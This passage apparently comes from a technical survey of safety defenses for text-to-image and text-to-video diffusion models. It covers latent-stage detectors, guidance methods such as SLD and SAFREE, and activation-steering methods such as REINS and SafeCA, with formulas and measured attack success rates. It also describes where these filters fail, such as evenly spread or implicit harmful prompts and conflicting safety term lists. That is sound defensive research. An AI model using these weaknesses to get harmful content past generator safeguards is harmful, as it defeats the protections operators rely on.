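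InGuard's detector reads the clean-latent estimate directly, without turning it into a picture. It is an image-recognition network with a new first layer that accepts the latent's channels. The scene becomes recognizable earlier in this estimate than in the current latent. In one example from a nine-step generator, the estimate was recognizable by the third or fourth step, while the current latent still looked like noise. In tests on five generators that take 9 to 20 steps, the detector classified the estimate at or just before the halfway point, so stopping a request skipped 50% to 56% of its denoising steps. The detector's F1 was 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points below that of a similar classifier on finished images.

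Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, found a signal that is available even earlier. Their detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), takes the hidden states of the two branches of classifier-free guidance at one layer and subtracts the unconditional one from the conditional one:

$$D_t = H_t(c) - H_t(\varnothing)$$

Both branches receive the same noise, so much of its effect should cancel, leaving mostly the prompt's influence on the picture. For each channel of $D_t$, CSTI computes the mean and the root mean square over all positions. It collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15, compresses them to 128 values and applies a linear classifier. The sampler needs no extra passes, because guidance has already computed both hidden states. Training used 144 examples of the unsafe concept and 256 harmless ones for each generator, none of which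 were jailbreak prompts.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, CSTI caught between 92% and 96% of unsafe inputs on five image generators. Using only step 5, it caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violence prompts. Combining three steps mainly reduced false positives. With thresholds set in advance on separate harmless prompts, single steps wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of harmless requests, while the combination flagged 4.2%. On video, LVD was likewise sensitive but unreliable with a single step and much better with several combined.

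CSTI's rates measure something slightly different from LVD's and FlowGuard's. Li and colleagues count every prompt from an unsafe collection as a case to catch, even if the picture would have been safe. Because $D_t$ isolates the prompt's contribution, CSTI is partly a prompt classifier, but it judges the generator's interpretation of the prompt rather than the wording. This is why it can decide before much of the picture exists. CSTI also needs a sampler that runs both the conditional and unconditional branches, since it subtracts one from the other, so it cannot work with a generator that has dropped the unconditional branch for speed.

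The same study retested two earlier detectors. IGD, from 2025, classifies the predicted noise, and Wukong reads hidden states from early steps using parts of the generator's cross-attention. At the same 5% false-positive rate, IGD caught 91% of unsafe inputs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 76% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Wukong's detection rate fell from 84% to 78%. Li and colleagues had to adapt both detectors to the newer architecture and had a competing method to promote, so the exact gaps deserve some caution. They did not test FlowGuard or InGuard, and no common test compares those two with CSTI.

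Stopping generation early reduces latency by less than the share of steps skipped. When CSTI blocks a request, it stops after 15 of 50 steps, skipping 70% of the denoising, but Li and colleagues measured a time reduction of 61% to 62% on the two transformer-based generators. InGuard's reduction of 50% to 56% is in steps rather than time. Neither reduction applies to requests that pass, because they run through every step.

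### Moving a detector to another generator

Most of these detectors work only with the generator they were trained for. InGuard has a separate detector for each generator, and CSTI has one for each combination of generator and unsafe concept. The CogVideoX probe covers a single model family, and Khatri and Prabhu leave models that use flow matching, such as Wan, to future work. A company that runs several generators and replaces them every few months would need to retrain its detectors often. Retraining is tolerable for CSTI, which needs 400 examples and a linear classifier, but much less so for LVD, which has 250 networks.

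FlowGuard comes closest to working on generators it wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues froze its classifier and applied it to four new image generators, fitting only a linear map for each, which requires no safety labels. F1 at step 20 was 0.88 on Qwen-Image, 0.87 on Z-Image and 0.74 on both Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On the two Stable Diffusion models, FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images.

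F1 is misleading for the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images because the Falconsai classifier scored 0.73 by flagging every image, almost the same as FlowGuard's 0.74. Accuracy distinguishes them better, at 0.58 for Falconsai and 0.80 for FlowGuard. FlowGuard transfers to this generator, but much less successfully than to the other two.

In LVD's only transfer test, Pang and colleagues applied classifiers trained on text-to-video clips to unsafe image-to-video clips from the same model. With the 20-step vote at $\lambda=0.6$, LVD caught 97% on VideoCrafter and 87% on AnimateDiff. When they required all 20 verdicts to be unsafe, the AnimateDiff figure dropped to 21%, compared with 74% for text-to-video. Some of the per-step classifiers had apparently stopped working on the new task, but their failures didn't show under the looser vote. An operator who changes the type of input a model takes should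 therefore check each classifier separately, even if the overall detection rate still looks acceptable.

None of the image studies ran a video generator, so their findings on linear decoding, the subtraction of guidance branches and transfer to an unseen generator cover only still images. *InGuard* lists video as future work. (A guard for streamed video, covered later, does read a video model's hidden states.) CSTI's method seems the easiest to apply to video, since many video samplers already run both guidance branches. Linear decoding may be harder because a latent frame in Wan usually represents four video frames. A linear map would have to recover four pictures from one latent frame or produce a single blurred one, which might be enough to detect nudity but would lose fast movement.

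LVD's 20-step vote cannot run on a generator with six steps, such as the Pika model described earlier. If InGuard's results on short image samplers also held for video, a detector for that model could classify a clip after about three steps and skip half of the denoising if the clip is stopped.

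## Experiments with guidance that pushes sampling away from unsafe concepts

Unlike detectors, guidance methods still give the user a clip, ideally without the unsafe part. Researchers developed almost all of them on image generators. Of the safety methods in this section, only SAFREE comes with measured results on video.

### Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion

The simplest method is the negative prompt, which replaces the null input of classifier-free guidance with text naming something unwanted. Write $e(c)$ for the noise prediction given the user's prompt and $e(c_S)$ for the prediction given the unwanted text. The sampler then uses

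$$\tilde e = e(c_S) + w\,\bigl(e(c)-e(c_S)\bigr)$$

and moves away from the unwanted thing. This still takes only two passes through the network per step. But users rely on negative prompts for their own purposes, and a service that fills the slot with safety terms takes that tool away from them.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* and presented at a 2023 conference, keeps the null input and adds a third prediction:

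$$\tilde e = e(\varnothing) + w\,\bigl(e(c)-e(\varnothing)-\gamma\bigr),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\bigl(e(c_S)-e(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $c_S$ is a list of 20 terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "theft", and $\gamma$ is the safety term. The weight $\mu$ is set separately for each number in the latent. It depends on the difference $D=e(c)-e(c_S)$:

$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min(1,\,|s_S D|) & \text{if } D<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

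The paper's formula for the weight uses a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a cap. Suppose the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.1, the prediction for the prompt is 0.3, and the prediction for the unsafe text is 0.4, with $w=7.5$. Ordinary guidance gives 1.6. With SLD, $D$ is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, the weight reaches its cap of 1, and the result is −0.65. If the unsafe prediction were 0.2, $D$ would be 0.1, which is above any threshold $\lambda$ that Schramowski and colleagues recommend, so SLD would leave the result at 1.6.

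The safety scale $s_S$ controls how quickly the weight reaches its cap. At a scale of 2,000, any difference larger than 0.0005 is enough to reach it. Raising the scale further brings more of the latent to full weight, but no value's weight can exceed the cap.

SLD also has a warm-up, during which the sampler leaves out the safety term for the first few steps. A strong push at the start can change the whole composition, so Schramowski and colleagues recommend waiting 5 to 20 steps, until the picture has begun to form, before editing it. A momentum term accumulates during the warm-up and strengthens the push wherever successive steps point the same way. Their weakest setting combines 15 warm-up steps with a scale of 200. The strongest has no warm-up, a scale of 5,000 and a threshold so high that $\mu$ is 1 almost everywhere. The formula then becomes $e(\varnothing)+w(e(c)-e(c_S))$, which differs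 from a negative prompt only in its first term.

Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P, their collection of 4,703 prompts written by real users. Classifiers flagged 39% of the images generated without a defense. A plain negative prompt reduced this to 18% and SLD's medium setting to 19%. Only SLD's strong and strongest settings beat the negative prompt, at 13% and 9%. The 9% figure is close to the classifiers' false-positive rate, so the true share may be lower. Only 1.5% of the I2P prompts have toxic wording, which suggests that the safety term can suppress content that a word filter would miss.

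### How SAFREE changes the prompt's embedding

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR in 2025) alters the text embedding that goes into the guidance formula but leaves the formula itself unchanged.

An operator first lists phrases for a concept to avoid. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and all weighted sums of those columns make up the toxic subspace. The matrix

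$$P_C = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

projects any vector onto that subspace, so $(I-P_C)$ keeps only the part at right angles to it.

SAFREE then looks for the tokens (words or pieces of words) that pull the prompt toward the subspace. It removes each token in turn, averages the embeddings of the rest, and measures how far that average lies from the subspace. If removing token $i$ leaves the prompt unusually far away, token $i$ was probably responsible for the toxicity. SAFREE flags it when

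$$\lVert (I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\rVert > (1+\alpha)\times \text{the mean distance for the other tokens}$$

where $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ is the average without token $i$ and $\alpha$ is 0.01.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the toxic subspace is the horizontal axis, so a vector's distance from it is its height. The prompt has three tokens: "boat" at (1, 3), "sea" at (1, 4) and "bloody" at (4, 1).

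| Token removed | Average of the other two | Distance | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.78 | No |
| sea | (2.5, 2) | 2 | 3.03 | No |
| bloody | (1, 3.5) | 3.5 | 2.27 | Yes |

SAFREE projects the flagged token from (4, 1) to (0, 1) and leaves the other two unchanged. The full formula for the replacement is $P_I(I-P_C)\,p$, where $P_I$ projects the result back onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages. This keeps the new vector similar to what the generator normally receives. In the example, those averages span the whole plane, so $P_I$ changes nothing. In a real embedding with many more dimensions, $P_I$ can put back a little of the toxic direction.

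The test compares tokens with each other, not with a fixed limit. If all three tokens were at (2, 1), the prompt would lie close to the toxic axis, but every distance would be 1 and SAFREE would flag nothing. SAFREE can therefore miss a harmful meaning that is spread evenly over a prompt. A harmless prompt will often have some token that exceeds the 1% margin, but the projection does little damage because it removes only the token's small toxic part.

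SAFREE uses the altered embedding for only the first $t'$ denoising steps, with

$$t'=10\times\text{sigmoid}\bigl(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\bigr)$$

rounded to a whole number. The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the altered version stays in use. The range is narrow, however. The sigmoid of a number between 0 and 2 lies between 0.5 and 0.88, so the printed formula always gives between five and nine steps. A 50-step sampler would therefore run on the original prompt for at least 41 steps. This can work only because the early steps settle the overall structure of the picture.

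The last component acts on features inside the model, as do the steering methods in the next section. During the altered steps, SAFREE computes these features under both the original and the altered embedding and applies a Fourier transform, which separates broad shapes and colors (low frequencies) from fine texture (high frequencies). It then shrinks some of the low-frequency features. According to the formula, these are the ones that are larger under the altered embedding, but a sentence in the text describes the opposite. This component has a smaller effect than the projection. On one set of adversarial nudity prompts, projection alone reduced the ASR from 98.7% to 41.7%, and the complete method reduced it to 38.4%.

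On a single graphics card, SAFREE and SLD each took about 9.8 seconds per image. Generators whose weights had been edited for safety, which need no extra computation during sampling, took about 6.8 seconds. A similar increase of almost half would add a lot of computing time to video generation.

### SAFREE's results on images and on video

For images, Yoon and colleagues mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured nudity. On I2P, SAFREE reduced the share of nude images from 17.8% to 3.4%, while the strongest setting of SLD reduced it to 11.5%. On four sets of prompts generated by attack programs, between 11% and 59% of attempts still succeeded against SAFREE. A later section covers such attacks.

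The video experiment was much smaller. It tested ZeroScope, an older model, and CogVideoX-5B, a diffusion transformer, on 296 toxic prompts in five categories from SafeSora, a video safety dataset. The language model GPT-4o judged each clip safe or unsafe from 16 frames. The paper gives only percentages, but these are consistent with one clip per prompt and the category sizes below, so the totals are calculated on that basis.

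| Category | Prompts | ZeroScope | With SAFREE | CogVideoX | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 72% | 51% | 80% | 59% |
| Racism | 45 | 73% | 58% | 73% | 64% |
| Sexual | 33 | 52% | 18% | 76% | 30% |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 67% | 37% | 93% | 48% |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76% | 52% | 76% | 56% |
| All | 296 | 70% | 47% | 79% | 55% |

SAFREE reduced the number of unsafe videos, but more than half of the CogVideoX clips remained unsafe. It worked best on sexual prompts and worst on racist ones, where the number of unsafe CogVideoX clips fell only from 33 to 29. One likely reason is that prompts usually name sexual content in a few words, whereas racism can depend on how a scene portrays the people in it. The smaller categories have too few clips for fine comparisons, since the improvement on terrorism with CogVideoX was only five clips. Yoon and colleagues reported no video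 figures for harmless prompts. They also did not run SLD on video, so the experiment can't show whether SAFREE or SLD works better there.

### Pushing away from pictures instead of words

SLD and SAFREE can avoid only what somebody thought to put in a list. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, replaced the list with a collection of unsafe images. Their method follows from how the clean-latent estimate averages over possibilities. Let $u$ be the probability that the current noisy latent leads to an unsafe picture. The ordinary estimate is then a mixture of two averages:

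$$\hat x_{\text{data}}=(1-u)\,\hat x_{\text{safe}}+u\,\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$\hat x_{\text{safe}}=\hat x_{\text{data}}+\frac{u}{1-u}\,\bigl(\hat x_{\text{data}}-\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}\bigr)$$

The push gets stronger as the danger grows, with a weight of 0.25 when $u$ is 20% and 4 when $u$ is 80%. Kim and colleagues point out that SLD's weight tends to do the reverse, shrinking as the prompt's prediction approaches the unsafe one. The cap in SLD hides most of this problem, because at high scales even a tiny difference between the two predictions gets the full weight.

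The equation is exact, but nobody knows $u$ or the true unsafe average. For nudity, Kim and colleagues estimated the unsafe average from 515 images, giving more weight to those most similar to the current latent, and multiplied the push by a tuned constant. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the practical method. On MMA-Diffusion, a set of 1,000 adversarial nudity prompts, 96.2% of undefended images were unsafe. The safe denoiser alone reduced this to 63.3%, SAFREE alone to 60.1%, and the two together to 46.9%, so the two methods apparently catch partly different cases.

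Kim and colleagues tested only images. A video version would need a collection of unsafe clips. Storing 515 latents of the size Wan uses would take only about 5 gigabytes, but the clips would have to cover many different movements as well as scenes.

SAFREE also decides how to change the embedding before any of the picture exists. Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG), which Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, uses the unfinished picture. A safety function $g$, for example a nudity classifier, scores the clean estimate, and STG moves the text embedding in the direction that raises the score:

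$$c \leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\, g\bigl(\hat x_0(x_t,c)\bigr)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the size of the move. Na and colleagues argue that pushing the latent directly along the gradient of $g$ distorts pictures unless $g$ is an accurate probability, and most classifiers only rank pictures correctly. Changing the embedding instead limits the correction to changes that some text could have produced. In their image tests, STG removed more nudity and violence than the earlier methods they compared it with.

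Ho and Salimans's warning about classifier gradients applies to STG when the same classifier also evaluates the images. STG also has to backpropagate the score through the whole denoising network to compute $\nabla_c$, which takes far more memory for a video transformer than for Stable Diffusion. Na and colleagues did not test STG on video.

### When to push, and how hard

SLD uses a warm-up that skips the first steps, so that its guidance edits details while preserving the composition. SAFREE and the safe denoiser act only during those first steps, to try to prevent an unsafe composition from forming.

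*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) argues for pushing early. Its method repels the sample from a set of unsafe images, strongly at first and then not at all. The paper supports this schedule with a theorem from control theory, which uses similar mathematics to keep robots away from obstacles. Under the theorem's assumptions, a fixed total amount of guidance helps more the earlier the sampler applies it. The reasoning works for a sample on the unsafe side of the boundary, because ordinary denoising may carry it further in and leave a later push with more to undo. But once the sample is on the safe side, the same assumptions allow denoising to move it back toward the boundary, which would favor a later push. The theorem is therefore weaker support for the schedule than the experiments, which cover only text-to-image generation.

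A fixed guidance weight strong enough to stop an attack can spoil an innocent picture, so other recent work adjusts the strength of the push at every step. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own noise predictions to estimate how much of the unwanted concept is present, then applies the smallest change that brings the estimate down to a target.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (DSC, 2026) targets prompts that mix harmful and harmless content. Most earlier methods handle these poorly because they use the same unsafe text to determine what to avoid, whether it is present, which way to push and when to stop. DSC runs on top of SLD or SAFREE and considers two corrections at each step: suppressing the unsafe content, or suppressing it while protecting the rest of the prompt. It rejects any correction that overlaps too much with the guidance direction for the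 harmless content, then applies the remaining one with the strongest evidence of unsafe content. If none remains, it adds no correction.

The tests of these methods share the MMA-Diffusion prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results are roughly comparable:

| Addition | ASR on top of SLD | ASR on top of SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 60.1% |
| Safe denoiser | — | 46.9% |
| Safety-Guided Flow | 29.7% | 42.3% |
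| Decoupled Safety Control | 16.9% | 16.7% |

DSC added only 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image. Replacing any one of DSC's five stages with SAFREE's default behavior raised the ASR to between 39% and 49%, so the method seems to need all five. The gains are large, but they were measured on fixed prompts that nobody had optimized against DSC, and DSC has no video results.

### Safety terms that cancel each other

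A real service has to block several kinds of harm at once, usually by putting all the unsafe terms into one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that this can undo most of the protection. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators, but generated images from them with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They varied which categories of terms the defense received. The SAFREE figures come from the paper's supplement.

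| Terms given to the defense | SLD, sexual prompts | SLD, violent prompts | SAFREE, sexual prompts | SAFREE, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.2% | 52.8% | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Matching category | 3.2% | 6.2% | 32.6% | 22.0% |
| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% | 72.6% | 41.0% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 63.0% | 26.6% |

SLD left 3.2% of the images from sexual prompts harmful when it used only the sexual terms, and 48.8% when it used all seven categories. Guidance against hate alone led to slightly more harmful images from these prompts than no defense.

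This happens because each category pushes in its own direction, and these directions partly oppose each other. If two equally strong pushes point 120 degrees apart, their average is only a quarter as strong along either direction. SLD feeds the network one combined text instead of averaging pushes, but Xiang and colleagues measured the combined push at each step and found that little of the sexual component remained. Protection against violent prompts weakened less, perhaps because many more of SLD's 20 terms concern violence than sex. The effect was smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3, where the share of harmful images from sexual prompts rose from 7.8% with the matching terms to 18.2% with all terms.

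Their remedy is to push away from only one category at each step. The sampler computes a separate prediction for every category and picks the one whose direction is closest to that of the user's prompt. On the T2VSafetyBench prompts, this reduced the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% with SLD, but only from 41.5% to 37.5% with SAFREE. Wording accounts for part of the gain with SLD, since replacing the default terms with synonyms brought plain SLD down to 14.8%. The method also needs nine predictions per step with SLD instead of three, which would greatly increase the computation for a video generator. Asking GPT-4o to choose the category once, from the prompt, gave 12.3% on the same benchmark and would add almost no computation per clip, but it did worse than plain SLD on another prompt set.

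This finding makes it harder to predict how these defenses would perform on a video service. No study covered here, including the one by Xiang and colleagues, has measured the conflict on video.

### Short samplers and harm that no word names

Many of these schedules assume a long sampling process. On a six-step model such as the Pika one described earlier, SLD's shortest recommended warm-up would leave a single step for the safety term, and SAFREE's altered embedding would cover at least five of the six. *VESFlow*, a 2026 method for fast image generators, is motivated by the same problem. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) offers a possible alternative for image and video models that sample in one to eight steps. It flips the sign of the values that the negative prompt contributes to attention, so the model subtracts those features instead of adding them. A workshop version lists Wan among the compatible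 models. But Guo and Du present the method as a general tool for negative prompts, and its value against jailbreak prompts is unknown.

Guidance by unsafe words also requires a generator that still associates those words with the unsafe concepts. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this problem. If developers have trained a model to forget a concept, its prediction for that concept may hardly differ from its unconditional prediction, which would shrink SLD's safety term toward zero.

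Methods that work on the embedding have a more basic limit. SAFREE can remove only what lies near the embeddings of the listed phrases. It will still detect some indirect wording because a text encoder takes context into account, but Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it misses implicit prompts and prompts that build up their meaning in steps. Every word in a prompt for the railing clip described earlier is ordinary, and projecting any one of them away would probably damage the scene without making it safe.

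SLD and STG have a better chance because they respond to the picture as it forms. However, STG's safety function could tell the railing clip from its harmless reversal only if it evaluated the frames in sequence. The safe denoiser compares the whole latent with stored examples, so a video version would be sensitive to the order of events, but only for sequences that closely resemble a stored example.

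## Experiments with steering inside the video model

Steering, unlike guidance, acts inside the network, often by adding a vector to the hidden state at one layer while the video is still noisy. The idea comes from language models, where moving the hidden state along a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. In 2026 several groups tried versions of steering on video generators.

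### How REINS finds a safety direction

REINS, the method that Kundu and colleagues published in June 2026, assumes that safe and unsafe videos produce different hidden states and that most of the difference lies along one direction. To find that direction, the researchers generated 500 clips from prompts likely to yield unsafe video, and a classifier labeled each clip safe or unsafe. They recorded the hidden states during the first half of the denoising steps and averaged them over all patches and all of those steps:

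$$r_i=\frac{1}{|K|\,S}\sum_{k\in K}\sum_{j=1}^{S}h_{j}^{(i,k)}$$

Here $h_j^{(i,k)}$ is the vector for patch $j$ of clip $i$ at step $k$, $S$ is the number of patches and $K$ is the set of early steps. Each clip becomes one vector per layer, with roughly 1,900 to 4,100 numbers depending on the model.

Supervised principal component analysis (supervised PCA) then picks the direction. Ordinary PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, which might reflect brightness or the choice of indoor or outdoor scenes. The supervised version finds the direction that depends most on the safety label. With only two labels, the algebra reduces to something simple, a unit vector pointing from the average unsafe clip to the average safe one:

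$$\delta=\frac{\bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert \bar r_{\text{safe}}-\bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

The paper's appendix describes a more elaborate version that computes a separate direction for each step and merges up to six components into it.

When a user requests a video, REINS adds this direction to every patch at one middle layer, during the first half of sampling only:

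$$\tilde h_j = h_j+\lambda\,\delta$$

The strength $\lambda$ controls the size of the push. Addition alone made colors drift or oversaturate, so REINS then rescales each channel $d$ (one position in the patch vectors) to the overall size it had before:

$$\hat h_{j,d}=\tilde h_{j,d}\,\frac{\lVert h_{\cdot,d}\rVert}{\lVert\tilde h_{\cdot,d}\rVert}$$

The norms are computed over all patches. Suppose a channel has the values −1 and 1 at two patches and the push adds 2 to both. The values become 1 and 3, and rescaling turns them into about 0.45 and 1.34. The average has moved from 0 to about 0.9, but the channel's norm is unchanged. If both values had started at 3, rescaling would have cancelled the push completely. At very large $\lambda$, every patch approaches the same vector, so the later layers can no longer distinguish parts of the picture.

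The right strength $\lambda$ ranges from 5 for the small Wan 2.1 model to 410 for the image-to-video version of CogVideoX-5B. Kundu and colleagues found that it roughly follows $\lambda\propto\rho^{1.3}$, where $\rho$ is the typical size of the hidden state divided by its cosine similarity to $\delta$. An operator can therefore estimate a strength for a new model without a full search. Calibrating and evaluating a model with 1.3 billion parameters took less than 24 hours on one graphics card. Steering adds no extra passes through the network.

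### Results on nine video models

Kundu and colleagues tested REINS on prompts from SafeSora and from SafeWatch-Bench, the benchmark published with the SafeWatch guardrail. The safety rate is the share of clips that the classifier labels safe. To measure quality, they used VideoAlign, an automatic preference model, to compare each steered clip with the unsteered clip from the same prompt and seed. A win rate of 50% means steering made no difference to quality on average.

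| Model | Safety rate, SafeSora | Visual / motion wins | Safety rate, SafeWatch-Bench | Visual / motion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 0.56 → 0.92 | 62% / 56.5% | 0.29 → 0.54 | 76% / 75.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.45 → 0.60 | 54% / 52% | 0.30 → 0.39 | 56% / 42% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 51.5% / 80% | 0.24 → 0.44 | 46.5% / 79% |
| Mochi-1 | 0.41 → 0.62 | 49% / 52.5% | 0.44 → 0.50 | 55.5% / 48% |
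| Allegro | 0.51 → 0.65 | 25.5% / 38.5% | 0.32 → 0.43 | 45.5% / 77% |
| LTX-Video | 0.75 → 0.99 | 62.5% / 67% | 0.46 → 0.74 | 36% / 64.5% |
| CogVideoX-5B, image-to-video | 0.47 → 0.70 | 20% / 25% | 0.08 → 0.30 | 59% / 53% |
| LTX-Video, image-to-video | 0.50 → 0.77 | 12% / 50% | 0.06 → 0.58 | 38% / 64% |
| Wan2.2-5B, image-to-video | 0.44 → 0.65 | 13% / 21% | 0.03 → 0.18 | 14% / 54.5% |
| Mean | 0.51 → 0.74 | 38.9% / 49.2% | 0.25 → 0.46 | 47.4% / 61.9% |

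REINS raised the safety rate of every model on both benchmarks, but about a quarter of the SafeSora clips and more than half of the SafeWatch-Bench clips remained unsafe. On SafeSora, LTX-Video produced almost no unsafe clips after steering, while 40% of the clips from CogVideoX-5B were still unsafe. The safety rate rose more than twice as much for the smaller CogVideoX model as for the larger one, so the method may not work as well on bigger models.

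Steering reduced visual quality most in image-to-video generation. On SafeSora, the unsteered clip scored higher on VideoAlign at least 80% of the time for all three image-to-video models, possibly because the model must also reproduce the starting image, which can conflict with the steering. Steering harmed motion quality less and often improved it. Kundu and colleagues think this is because the unsteered models often produced incoherent motion when they followed the unsafe prompts.

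The same kind of classifier supplied the labels used to find the direction and graded the steered clips, so REINS could partly be exploiting the classifier's mistakes. A second classifier, trained on the other benchmark and not used to find the direction, showed the same shift from unsafe to safe. This makes a simple artifact less likely, but both classifiers use the same image encoder and may share its weaknesses.

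A larger gap is that Kundu and colleagues tested REINS only on unsafe prompts, although it adds its steering direction to every request, including one for dolphins following a boat.

### Why middle layers work best

Information about safety builds up steadily as the hidden state passes through the layers. Kundu and colleagues measured how strongly the hidden states depended on the safety label and found the greatest dependence near the end of the network. Steering, however, worked best about halfway through, for example at layer 15 of 30 in Wan.

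Early layers have not yet combined the prompt and the noisy picture into anything like a scene, so a safety direction has little to act on. Late layers contain the most information, but few layers remain after them to turn the altered hidden state into a coherent video. Steering in the middle layers lets the remaining layers build a different scene around the change.

Kundu and colleagues also tried the same procedure on the noisy latent before it enters the network. At low strengths the clips looked unchanged, and at high strengths they turned into noise or a single color. The setting they chose for the comparison gave a safety rate of 0.49 on Wan, slightly below the undefended model's 0.52.

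Steering at late layers gave a perfect safety rate of 1.0, but only because the videos had collapsed and no longer showed anything recognizable for the classifier to flag. Choosing the layer with the highest safety rate would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst. REINS avoids this by considering only layers where visual and motion quality stay close to those of the unsteered model.

Collapse can also go unnoticed even when a study measures quality. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure quality on harmless prompts and safety on sensitive ones, so a defense can ruin every picture from a sensitive prompt and still score well on both tests. The quality comparisons for REINS avoid this problem because they use the unsafe prompts themselves.

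Milder damage to a video can also improve a safety score. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ways of removing nudity from HunyuanVideo clips. Setting the model's internal features to zero wherever nudity appeared gave the lowest nudity rate, 6.6%, compared with 7.1% for their preferred method. But it also changed the rest of the scene more. Structural similarity to the original clip (SSIM, where 100 means identical) was 54, compared with 66 for the preferred method.

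Evidence from image generators partly supports the choice of middle layers. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained steering on six kinds of harm in the image model FLUX.1 and then adapted it to sexual content. Adaptation reduced the overall share of unsafe images from 24.3% to 18.9% at a middle position but raised it from 21.8% to 24.4% at a late one. Steering at the late position also altered the images more, though they did not collapse. The problem at that position was that steering adapted to one kind of harm did not carry over well to the others.

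### Damping unusual attention to the prompt

REINS does not identify which words caused a problem. Cross-attention offers a way to identify them, because it is where patches receive information from the text. Each token there has a key, which determines how much a patch attends to it, and a value, which is the information the patch receives. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that weakens the keys and values of tokens that attract unusual attention.

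The first SafeCA experiment compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 harmless ones in a generator with 28 cross-attention layers. The attention patterns of the two groups grew further apart as denoising continued, especially in deeper layers. SafeCA acts at the 16 layers where the patterns differed most, during the first 60 steps, to keep them from growing apart before the difference builds up.

At each chosen layer and step, the method stores reference statistics from harmless prompts: the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the attention, its main directions of variation, and a threshold $\tau$ that about 85% of the harmless prompts stay below. Around 64 harmless prompts are enough. During generation, SafeCA computes how far a token's attention $a$ lies from the mean, $z=(a-\mu)/s$, and multiplies the token's key and value by the product of three factors:

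$$G_1=e^{-0.7\max(0,\,z-\tau)},\qquad G_2=\frac{\text{clip}(a,\;\mu-0.2s,\;\mu+0.2s)}{a},\qquad G_3=1-0.05\,\sigma(d-\tau)$$

$G_1$ shrinks tokens whose attention exceeds the threshold. $G_2$ brings attention back to a narrow band around the mean. $G_3$, the adapter, responds to the distance $d$ between the whole attention pattern and the harmless patterns, with $\sigma$ rising smoothly from 0 to 1.

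Suppose the mean attention is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the threshold is 1. A token with attention 0.16 lies three standard deviations above the mean, so $G_1$ is about 0.25. Clipping gives 0.104, so $G_2$ is 0.65. The adapter removes at most another 5%, which leaves the token's key and value at about 15% of their original size.

On 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench, $G_1$ alone reduced the ASR from 54.3% to 34.7%. Adding $G_2$ lowered it to 27.8%, and then adding the adapter lowered it to 23.9%. This last drop is about 11 prompts, so the adapter's benefit is less certain than that of $G_1$ or $G_2$.

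Liang and colleagues also compared SafeCA with earlier defenses on two open-weight generators:

| Defense | ASR, Open-Sora | ASR, CogVideo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.32% | 62.14% |
| SAFREE | 38.15% | 36.51% |
| T2VShield | 29.53% | 34.29% |
| SafeCA | 23.41% | 27.56% |

The reduction of about 20% given in the paper's abstract is relative to the rate for T2VShield, a defense that rewrites prompts and checks finished clips. The drop from 29.53% to 23.41% is about 6 percentage points, or 20.7% of T2VShield's rate. Compared with no defense, SafeCA cut the ASR by more than half on both generators. Human raters counted somewhat more successful attacks against SafeCA, 25.8% on Open-Sora and 33.4% on CogVideo. SafeCA adds 0.1 seconds per video, while T2VShield adds 17.1 seconds.

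Steering also changes the clips generated from harmless prompts. The settings make this almost unavoidable, since about 15% of the harmless reference prompts exceed the threshold at any given layer and step. The band for $G_2$ is even narrower, and if attention followed a normal distribution, about 42% of harmless values would lie above it. In the tests, clips from harmless prompts had an SSIM of only 0.34 to the undefended clips, where 1 means identical. SAFREE scored lower, at 0.19. A clip can differ a lot from the original and still be a good answer to the prompt, but a user who liked the undefended version would get a noticeably different one.

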